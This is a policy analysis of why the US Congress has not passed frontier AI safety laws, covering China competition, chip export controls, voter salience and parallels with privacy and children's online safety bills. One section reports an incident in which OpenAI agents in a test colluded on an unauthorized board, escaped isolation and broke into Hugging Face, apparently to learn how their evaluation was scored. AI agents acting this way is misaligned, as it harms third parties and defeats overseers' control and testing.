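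## Competition with China as an argument against regulation

Ted Cruz's case for light regulation was partly about China. Fox News summarized his position as wanting to unchain AI so that the United States would have an edge over its adversaries. President Trump, Speaker Mike Johnson, free-market analysts and some Democrats have used versions of the same argument. Spelled out, it makes four claims:

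1. Safety duties would slow American AI developers.
2. Chinese developers would not slow down to match.
3. The delay would cost the United States its lead.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the duties would prevent.

The first three claims are empirical. The fourth also depends on how someone weighs Chinese dominance against, for example, a biological attack planned with an AI model's help.

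### How much would safety duties slow developers?

The evidence that regulation would slow American AI companies consists mostly of predictions. Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, told a House committee that European rules and "excessive" state mandates would squeeze these companies and undercut efforts to stay ahead of China. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, warned that state-by-state regulation would "drag this industry into a halt," according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. Both were describing the combined effect of many laws, so their warnings are weak evidence about the effect of a single federal testing rule.

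A rule would reduce the American lead over China more if it delayed work on a developer's next model as well as the release of the current one. Suppose American companies are six months, or about 180 days, ahead of Chinese ones, and a rule requires the 45 days of government access in Mark Warner's bill. If a developer keeps working on its next model during those 45 days, each model comes out 45 days late, and the delay never grows. If the rule also stopped that work, each generation would add another 45 days, and the lead would be gone after four generations.

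Any delay from testing, reporting and audits would mostly affect releases. Several developers already give CAISI early access voluntarily, so some of the 45 days would overlap with tests they do anyway. The tests would still take up expert staff, and an understaffed agency could miss its deadlines. But the China argument is much stronger against a halt to development, or against the waiting period in Dario Amodei's plan.

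### China's own rules and the size of the lead

Since August 2023, China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* have required companies whose public chatbots could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. American developers face no such government check. But the Chinese check is largely about political content, and it doesn't apply to models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public. The measures therefore give little reason to think China would slow down if Congress passed a safety law.

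The size of the American lead is harder to establish. Sam Altman told Cruz's committee in May 2025 that the United States was ahead, but not by a huge amount of time. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) reports a Chinese estimate more favorable to the United States. In January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years at 20 percent at most, mainly because China was short of computing power. As of December 2026, the strongest models are still American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind.

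A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI is about to improve very quickly, but in that case the risk of losing control of it is also greater. Beall (2025), a former Defense Department official, told the House select committee on China that there were two races, a familiar one for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage and another toward artificial superintelligence. Building superintelligence first would be worth little if the winner couldn't control it.

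The United States could also lose its lead through theft. If Chinese agents copied a frontier model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, China would have the model without training it. A law that made developers secure their weights would protect the lead, even if it slowed them slightly. An unsafe model could also weaken the US position by damaging American networks or causing a disaster that led to much harsher rules.

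### From the 2023 hearings to Johnson's "edge"

In the early hearings, some witnesses treated safety rules as compatible with competition with China. Amodei told the Blumenthal-Hawley subcommittee in July 2023 that the United States should secure its chip supply to keep its lead and require testing of new models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, testified before the same subcommittee in September 2024. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), which she wrote with two co-authors, argued that regulation would not cause the United States to lose its lead, partly because Chinese language models were two or three years behind.

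DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made that estimate look out of date. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a reasoning model that performed almost as well as one OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, and Trump called DeepSeek's progress a "wake-up call" for American industry.

Members of Congress favored different responses to competition from China. Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut American AI development off from China. He and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, also urged the administration to tighten limits on chip sales. Cruz argued at his May hearing, titled "Winning the AI Race", that the way to win was to out-innovate China and avoid European-style rules.

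DeepSeek's R1 is poor evidence for the lesson Cruz drew from it. When Chinese developers narrowed the gap, the main federal requirement on their American rivals was Biden's reporting rule, which did not delay releases.

From then on, Republican leaders used China mainly to argue for overriding state laws. Speaker Johnson defended the 2025 moratorium on those laws by telling The Daily Signal that heavy AI regulation by "deep blue states" could leave the country compromised against China. He added that some of the analysis behind this was classified. That November, Trump wrote that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us," MeriTalk reported. In a joint statement issued through the House Judiciary Committee in March 2026, House leaders gave beating China as a reason to pass the White House framework. Four days later, Johnson promised to "regulate only where we must," according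 to the Office of Speaker Johnson (2026).

Some Democrats agreed that slowing down was dangerous. When Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data center construction, Liccardo (2026), a California Democrat, responded in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* that slowing innovation would "ensure that China writes the rules for the next century."

On September 15, 2026, after several AI executives had called for a slowdown, Johnson said the country could not have a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China," Roll Call reported. Most of the frontier bills did not contain a moratorium. Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence came closest, while the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would apply only to particular models.

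Johnson also said that companies should slow down if they wanted to. A voluntary slowdown would shrink the lead as much as a mandatory one of the same length, so he seems to have objected to government control at least as much as to lost time.

### The talks with China in September and November 2026

If fear of falling behind China was a major obstacle, resistance to safety duties should have eased once China showed willingness to accept similar limits. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

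Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

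The talks do not seem to have changed what members said about domestic rules. On December 3 Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, opened a hearing by saying that the race to control machine intelligence would have a winner and that losing was "not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The apparent lack of change is a weak test of the China argument, though, because China had not accepted any limit on its developers that an American law could match.

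### Chip export controls

Scott's hearing was about chips, and worry about China is a reason to regulate those. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, which American companies design and China cannot make in sufficient numbers. For years, members of both parties supported limits on selling them to China.

Trump loosened those limits. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip far more powerful than those previously allowed. His adviser David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to build up its own chipmakers. According to Khawam, the resulting rule would have let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what its factories were expected to make in 2026.

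Congress had already tried to restrict chip sales to China through the GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. The bill would have required chipmakers to fill American orders before selling to China. The Senate put it in a package of noncontroversial amendments to its defense bill in October 2025 (Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). AI safety advocates supported it, and so did Microsoft and Amazon, because it would protect their chip supply. Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final defense bill (TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*).

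Members who wanted tougher limits tried again with three bills. The table gives the bills' terms, as reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), and the committee votes, as listed by American Compass, a conservative think tank.

| Bill | Main requirements | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, to China for at least 18 months; 30 days for Congress to block licenses for other advanced chips | Approved 42 to 2, January 2026 |
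| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad | Approved 42 to 0, March 2026 |
| MATCH Act | Limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China, with 150 days for allies to adopt similar rules | Approved a version |

The 30-day review gives Congress less power than it appears to. Khawam notes that it copies the procedure for arms sales, under which members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval but never blocked a sale, because the president can veto the resolutions. The Blackwell ban doesn't depend on such a vote, but senators had shortened it from two years to 18 months by July, when they added the three bills to their version of the defense bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)).

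China's embassy objected to the chip curbs (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), as did the White House and much of the technology industry (Chalfant 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). In September Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the provisions (Mills 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*).

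### The investigation of Nvidia's chief executive

In November, news broke that Huang had had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence. Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that the news made the chip bills more likely to pass (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). Huang resigned, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. Leaders of both parties, including the Republican chairs of three House committees, promised to keep investigating (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026).

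House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on December 1. Two days later he told Scott's committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had followed export rules. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman 2026, in *Jensen Huang hearing*). At the hearing, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his GAIN AI Act, according to Faisal.

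Scott endorsed the three bills for the first time that day (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to add them to the defense bill, and that negotiators expected to release its final text within days. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing. None had become law by December 4.

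### Which rules the argument blocks

The chip bills bind American companies and could cost Nvidia a great deal of money, so concern about China doesn't block every rule on American business, and it can even help one pass. The defense bill that Trump signed in December 2025 included the FIGHT China Act, which restricts American investment in Chinese technology, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Highlights Banking Wins in FY26 NDAA, Condemns CCP Influence* (2025). Supporters can argue that these measures hurt China more than the United States. That argument is harder to make for safety duties on American frontier developers, because Chinese developers would not have to follow them.

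Still, some of the members most worried about China also wanted safety requirements. Hawley sponsored legislation to make testing compulsory, and the Romney group called its 2024 bill the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. Warren said at Scott's hearing that she would fight to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence," but that people who disagreed about AI regulation could agree on keeping American AI from China's military.

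The argument probably mattered most in the House, where Johnson controlled the floor and cited China as a reason for leaving AI companies alone. In the Senate, the recorded objections of September 2026 were mainly about the Commerce Department's power, state laws and haste. The White House's use of the argument is hard to reconcile with its chip policy. Sacks argued that selling chips to China would preserve American influence, but a country worried about losing its lead would ordinarily keep its best hardware from its rival before objecting to a 45-day safety test.

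## Voter attention and the effect of AI incidents

Speaker Mike Johnson would have found it harder to keep AI bills off the House floor if his members had feared losing their seats over them. Few had reason to, because although most Americans wanted stricter AI rules, hardly any chose a candidate on that basis. An issue's salience is the weight voters give it when they vote, which is separate from how many people take each side. A member who ignores a popular issue with low salience loses almost no votes.

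In a hypothetical House district where 300,000 people vote, 80 percent might favor AI safety rules while 1 percent, or 3,000 people, treat AI as their most important issue. Many of them already support the member or never would, so perhaps 1,000 votes are at stake. Most House members win by more than ten points, which in this district is 30,000 votes.

### Support for rules, 2023 to 2025

The table compares three surveys on AI rules with Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants to slow AI development, sponsored the 2023 survey. The nonpartisan Pew Research Center ran its own. Gallup ran the 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen the United States in its technology competition with China.

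| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Should AI development slow down or speed up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 adults | Is the bigger worry that government will not go far enough in regulating AI, or that it will go too far? | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| Gallup and SCSP, April–May 2025 | 3,128 adults | Should government keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first even if that means fewer rules? | 80% keep rules, 9% put speed first |
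| Gallup, monthly, July 2024 to March 2025 | National samples of adults | What is the most important problem facing the country? (open-ended) | Under 0.5% named computers or technology |

The 2023 result deserves some discounting because an advocacy group chooses its questions with a purpose. But the largest majority for rules came from the survey with SCSP, whose interest in beating China might have led it to prefer faster AI development. That survey's question also mentioned data security, which people may want regardless of their views on catastrophic risk. Unlike the questions in the other two surveys, it mentioned slower AI development as a drawback of rules.

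Gallup's open-ended question is a harder test of how much people care, because respondents have to think of the problem themselves. In every month of the second half of 2024, less than half a percent named "Advancement of computers/technology", and in two of those months nobody did (Gallup (2025)). Gallup (2025) found the same in February and March 2025.

The category is an imperfect measure of concern about AI. It includes other technology, and Gallup might have counted someone who feared losing a job to AI under unemployment. But people could name more than one problem, which should have helped a secondary worry like AI show up. According to Gallup (2026), the answers in the July 2026 survey added up to 133 percent. Fewer than six of the 1,200 people interviewed mentioned computers or technology.

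Congressional staff had a similar impression of voters. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior aides which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms. Only 6 percent chose AI and data centers, while 93 percent chose inflation and the cost of living. Both shares were almost the same among Democratic and Republican aides.

Low voter attention doesn't fully explain why no law passed, because Congress passes many laws that voters never hear about. It does explain why members had little reason to overcome other obstacles. A committee chair who shelved a frontier AI bill risked no angry calls from constituents, but advancing it might annoy a company, the White House or a colleague. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business lobbying works best on issues the public isn't following.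 If he is right, low voter attention also made the industry's spending more effective.

However, R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators also worry about opinions voters don't yet hold strongly, because a disaster or an opponent's advertisement could suddenly make those opinions matter. By that reasoning, a member in 2024 should have worried a little about having to explain a vote against AI safety rules if an accident followed. But Congress held no recorded votes on such rules, so opponents had no vote to cite in an advertisement.

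### What changed in 2026

The best-known rise in public concern about AI was over by August 2023. Hickok and Rotenberg cite Pew's finding that 37 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 52 percent in June 2026. But Pew had already measured 52 percent in August 2023, and the figure then stayed within two points of that. A general rise in concern therefore can't explain why Congress was so much busier with AI in 2026. Concern did rise among younger adults, with the share of those aged 18 to 34 who were more concerned than excited going from 40 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026.

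People turned against data centers much faster than against AI in general. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll by the news site Heatmap that found the public evenly split, with 44 percent in support. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that by May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data center built in their area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. The poll questions may have differed, but probably not by enough to explain such a large change.

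Electricity prices drove much of the opposition. According to Fortune (2025), the first signs came in the November 2025 elections, when anger about power bills helped Democrats win in Virginia and New Jersey. The share of workers who told Gallup they feared that technology would make their jobs obsolete also rose seven points in a year, to 27 percent in September 2026 (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

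A month later, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast," according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People in both parties shared this worry (Associated Press, 2026). But in 2023, a large majority already wanted AI to slow down.

### What the exit poll measured

The main evidence that AI had become a voting issue by November 2026 is an exit poll. Hickok and Rotenberg, citing NBC News, wrote that 56 percent of midterm voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) both described a narrower question, about "AI data centers." CBS also found that AI data centers were a major factor for over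 half of voters, but this probably isn't independent confirmation, since the big television networks have long shared one exit poll.

With either wording, the answers can't show how many people voted on frontier AI safety. People whose electricity bills had gone up, people afraid of losing their jobs, and people afraid that humans would lose control of AI could all have called the issue a major factor. In *Reason*'s view, electricity prices were the main concern. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) relays an account of focus groups that raised other complaints. Some participants called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works," and some wondered whether the centers would expand surveillance.

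Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the same Newsweek panel that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control. That feeling might make people receptive to a frontier AI safety law, but it isn't a demand for one.

Polls that ask whether an issue was a major factor also produce high numbers, because a voter can say yes to every issue on the list. Far fewer people picked AI when pollsters made them choose one issue. In an October NBC poll, 3 percent said AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI was the main reason for 1 percent of votes, the lowest share of any option. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, health care and the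 war with Iran were voters' top priorities.

Reason argued that the 3 percent figure was still impressive, since nobody would have given that answer in 2024, and that anger about data centers was adding to anger about the cost of living. Both points are fair, but the second implies that much of the AI backlash was about prices, and a law requiring companies to test their models for catastrophic risks would not lower prices.

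Local ballot measures are better evidence of what people would vote for. Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 contests on Election Day, according to Mills. Voters approved 27 measures against development and rejected 13 that supported it. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

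The effect on candidates is less clear. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) noted that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. A poll for the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). Yet Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. *Reason* suggested that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so Democrats had less of a contrast to advertise.

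Cygnal's survey also offers some support for Arnold's view. Respondents ranked AI last among the reasons for their vote, but when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. A member who voted against AI rules could still have trouble defending that vote.

### How a disaster can lead to a law

A visible disaster can make an issue prominent within days. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), argued that major legislation becomes possible when officials recognize a problem at the same time as a workable proposal is ready and the political mood is favorable. He called this a policy window and thought it usually closed quickly. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), studied the sudden, rare and harmful events that can open one. The public and officials learn of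 these events at about the same time.

Congress passed safety laws after two earlier disasters, and in both cases legislators already had a proposal. In the autumn of 1937, a poisonous liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. A bill to require safety testing of new drugs had been stuck in Congress since 1933, and it became law in June 1938. After the Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act. It had argued over similar bills since the 1970s.

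Attention can fade much faster than that. In June 2022, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, 55 percent of voters called gun policy extremely important to their vote. Gallup (2022) found that the figure had dropped 17 points by October. Congress had already passed a gun law in June, a month after the shooting.

Looking only at the disasters that led to laws would overstate this effect. After the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, about nine in ten Americans supported wider background checks for gun buyers. The following April, a bipartisan proposal got 54 votes in the Senate and failed because it needed 60 to overcome a filibuster. Public attention had got the proposal a floor vote, which no frontier AI bill has had.

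### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI's nearest equivalent came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

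OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot." Supporters of frontier AI bills had warned about this kind of event, in which many AI systems work together to do something their developer hasn't authorized. But it fit only part of Birkland's description. It was sudden and alarming, but nobody died, and many voters had probably never heard of the victim. An attack on a website by hundreds of software agents is also harder to picture than an oil-covered beach.

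Gallup's monthly figures fit this reading. According to its *Most Important Problem*, under 0.5 percent of Americans named computers or technology as the most important problem in July, and 1 percent did in August, September and October. The three months at 1 percent may reflect a small real increase, but the figure was also 1 percent in April, before the break-in. In October, 26 percent named the government and 17 percent the cost of living.

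The break-in had a larger effect on members of Congress than on voters. Congress was away for most of August. In September, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cited attacks by AI agents when they asked for a vote on their testing bill. Other senators sought quick passage of their own bills, and House Democrats called for delaying the recess. The House still left to campaign without voting on a frontier AI bill.

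It is unclear how much of this activity the break-in caused. Several AI executives called for a slowdown that September, and an election was approaching. Some of the main proposals, including the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the draft behind the FRONTIER Act, were older than the break-in. The break-in seems to have given sponsors a stronger argument for bills they already wanted to pass.

The agents' break-in at Hugging Face also complicated the case for some of those bills, because it happened during a test. A rule requiring companies to test models before release would not, by itself, have prevented it. A law aimed at this danger would need to cover how companies run their tests and use models internally. The FRONTIER Act would let the government restrict internal use, while Mark Warner's bill mainly concerned access to models before release.

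### Did rising attention move Congress?

Low voter attention fits the record from 2023 to 2025 well. Bills died with little public notice, congressional leaders spent the time on other business, and no member appears to have lost a seat over the lack of a law. It fits the autumn of 2026 less well. If voter inattention had been the main obstacle, the break-in and the public anger about AI should have led to committee markups and floor votes. Instead, two senators blocked requests for quick passage, Ted Cruz's talks with Amy Klobuchar stalled, and no committee marked up a frontier AI bill before the election.

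Attention to AI rose, but it mostly went to data centers, and Congress responded on that issue. In September the House passed a bill on who pays for the electricity data centers use, in the same weeks that Johnson was declining to bring up frontier AI bills. Mamo noted that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania also became more skeptical of data centers as Election Day approached.

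This comparison is the best evidence that voter attention mattered. The same House, with the same Speaker and under the same president, took up electricity, the part of AI policy that voters were angry about. The comparison is imperfect because the electricity bill was weak and required far less of AI developers than the FRONTIER Act would. An electricity bill with strong duties might have met as much resistance as safety legislation did.

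A defender of the salience explanation could reply that legislators respond to elections after seeing the results. This has some merit, because members can't be sure which issues influenced voters until the votes are counted, and an election also replaces some members. But the House's electricity bill shows that Congress can act before an election when it thinks voters care. For frontier safety, the reply works only if members learned in November that voters cared more than they had thought, and members have little reason to conclude that from the polls.

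### The incoming majority

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) wrote that opposition to data centers helped shape important races and that the industry's super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. The new members take office on January 3, 2027.

Within days of the election, Democrats were preparing many AI bills. *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026) cited a Reuters report that these would include protection from rising energy prices and rules on AI companies' liability for harm their products cause. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, planned a single "mega" bill on data centers' electricity costs, water use and secrecy, according to the trade publication Broadband Breakfast. Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, promised "responsible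 regulations for AI while also fostering innovation."

These plans mostly match what voters had complained about. A liability law comes closest to frontier safety, because developers who might have to pay damages have a reason to be careful. But a law that only made developers pay for harm afterward would not count as a frontier AI safety law.

Some Democrats wanted to go further. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (December 4, 2026) reported that the party argued AI's rapid development required action, and described models that had "gone rogue with unauthorized cyberattacks." Several Democratic senators also wanted a select committee on AI.

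The first months of 2027 will test the salience explanation better than the lame-duck session. If the new committee chairs quickly mark up bills on electricity prices but leave frontier safety for later, they will probably be following voters' priorities. If they take up both, the change of party control will have mattered more than what voters said about AI, since most voters still considered frontier safety a minor issue in November. Donald Trump will still be president, and unlike most members of Congress, he has defended data centers even as voters turned against them.

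## Comparison with privacy, children's online safety and the technology bills that passed

Frontier AI is one of several technology subjects on which members of Congress wrote many bills but passed no general law. Federal privacy legislation stalled under three successive chairs of the same House committee, and the Kids Online Safety Act stalled even after 91 senators had voted for it. But in 2024 and 2025 Congress passed three well-known technology laws. One required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose the American market. Another required platforms to take down intimate images published without consent. The third regulated stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value against the dollar. If one cause generally explains why technology bills fail, it should apply to the bills that stalled but not to these three laws.

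### Privacy bills

In the summer of 2022, Congress was closer to passing a federal privacy law than it has ever been to passing a frontier AI law. Frank Pallone, then chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and its senior Republican, Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, had introduced the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. The bill would have limited the personal data companies could collect and let people see, correct and delete it. It would also have required the largest data holders to assess the harm their algorithms might do.

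Two disputes had held up privacy bills for years. Republicans and businesses wanted a federal law to override state ones, while Democrats wanted people to be able to sue companies for breaking it. The 2022 bill gave each side part of what it wanted. It would have overridden most state privacy laws, with a list of exceptions, and allowed private lawsuits after a two-year delay. The committee approved it 53 to 2 in July.

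Both votes against the bipartisan privacy bill came from California Democrats. California had the country's strongest privacy law, which voters had strengthened by ballot measure in 2020. In September Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, said the bill did not guarantee Californians the protections they already had, and she never scheduled a vote. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the bill's enforcement was too weak and didn't take it up.

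Neither obstacle remained in April 2024. Pelosi was no longer Speaker, and Cantwell had written a new draft, the American Privacy Rights Act, with McMorris Rodgers, who now chaired the committee. The bill moved quickly at first, and a subcommittee approved it in May. The sponsors then removed sections on civil rights and algorithms to win Republican votes, and lost the support of civil rights groups as a result. House Republican leaders still objected, largely because the bill let people sue. On June 27 McMorris Rodgers canceled the full committee's markup minutes before it was due to start, and she retired the following January.

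Her successor, Brett Guthrie, started over in 2025 with an all-Republican working group. The group produced the SECURE Data Act, which had a House hearing on June 3, 2026. The bill would replace 22 state laws with one national standard, according to *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026), from the news agency IANS. Guthrie defended it at the hearing with an argument also used in the AI debate, saying, "We're competing with China to innovate." Supporters called the bill a commonsense extension of the state laws, while opponents said it favored companies over consumers (Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*). In September it was one of 49 pending federal privacy bills, according to *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), from Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy software. It does not appear to have reached the House floor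 by early December.

Delay made it harder to agree on overriding state privacy laws. Only five states had a general privacy law when the House committee voted in July 2022, so members from the other 45 could vote to override such laws without losing one of their own. By June 2026, 22 states had one, which gave more members a reason to refuse a single national standard, although businesses had a much better case for it by then. With three state laws in 2026, frontier AI was still at the stage privacy had reached before 2022.

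Pallone and McMorris Rodgers did get one privacy bill passed together. It banned data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other foreign adversaries. They introduced it in March 2024, the House approved it 414 to 0 two weeks later, and it became law in April as part of a foreign aid package. This comparison is unusually close because the sponsors, the committee and the general subject were the same. But the ban didn't override state privacy laws or let people sue, it bound far fewer companies, and its supporters could present it as a defense against China. We can't tell which of these differences mattered most.

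### The Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) drew public attention, so low attention can't explain what happened to it. Parents whose children had died after bullying, sexual blackmail or drug sales on social media campaigned for it in person for years. One of them, Maurine Molak, had flown from Texas to Washington more than 20 times, according to The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*. The general public was receptive too. KFVS's *Congress lags on kids’ social media protections* (2026) describes a Pew survey in which about 60 percent of Americans supported banning social media for children under 16, a much stricter measure than KOSA.

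Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in 2022. Its main provision is a duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors, including eating disorders, depression and compulsive use. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 on July 30, 2024, together with an update to the children's privacy law. Chuck Schumer had used the slower floor procedure, with a cloture vote on July 25. On July 31 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the AI bills that he never brought to the floor. He was evidently willing to give floor time to a technology bill when parents were asking for it and he knew he had the votes.

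The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a weaker version of the bill in September 2024, but Speaker Mike Johnson never allowed a floor vote. That December he said Congress had to be sure the duty of care did not "open the door for violations of free speech," according to The Record.

This objection has some force, because a platform that could face penalties for contributing to a teenager's eating disorder might delete every post about dieting, including useful ones, if deletion costs less than a lawsuit. Supporters reply that the duty applies to design features such as endless scrolling, not to posts. That distinction is hard to maintain for recommendation systems, because they choose which posts people see. Some Democrats were also worried. *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (Senator Markey's office, 2026) records his fear that officials could use the law against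 LGBTQ+ young people.

Some companies also lobbied against the duty of care. Meta and the trade group NetChoice, whose members include Google, opposed the bill, while Microsoft, Snap and X endorsed it. The American Civil Liberties Union would have opposed the bill without encouragement from Meta. But because companies and civil liberties groups made much the same argument, Johnson's stated reason doesn't show which of them influenced him.

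#### Two versions in 2026

The text of the bill that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved in March 2026 was at least the third version Republicans had written in two years, and Democrats had opposed all of them, according to The Washington Times (2026). It was part of a larger package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which the committee approved on a party-line vote. Republicans could lose only one of their own votes on the House floor, and more than one of them disliked the package.

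In June Guthrie and Pallone, now the committee's ranking member, agreed to add privacy protections for minors and a registry of data brokers to the package, and to let states keep or pass stricter laws. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) quotes Pallone calling the package "a floor, not the ceiling." On June 29 the House passed it 267 to 117 under suspension of the rules, 11 votes more than the two-thirds it needed.

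The deal replaced the duty of care with a requirement that platforms have "reasonable policies" against a shorter list of harms, which included threats of violence, sexual exploitation and drug sales but not depression or eating disorders. Neither version was popular with the industry, but Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) cites an industry source who found the House standard more familiar and easier to work with. Blackburn called the House text "toothless" and said the Senate would not accept it.

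The White House had tried to use KOSA to get Congress to preempt state AI laws. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) described a plan in June under which Congress would block state AI regulation for three years and in return pass an age verification requirement, a bill against unauthorized digital replicas, and KOSA. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that children's groups were uncomfortable with the trade and that White House officials disagreed about how many state laws to override. The House package contained no AI preemption. Combining two disputed subjects meant that each also faced the other's opponents, and the broad frontier AI draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June carried the same risk.

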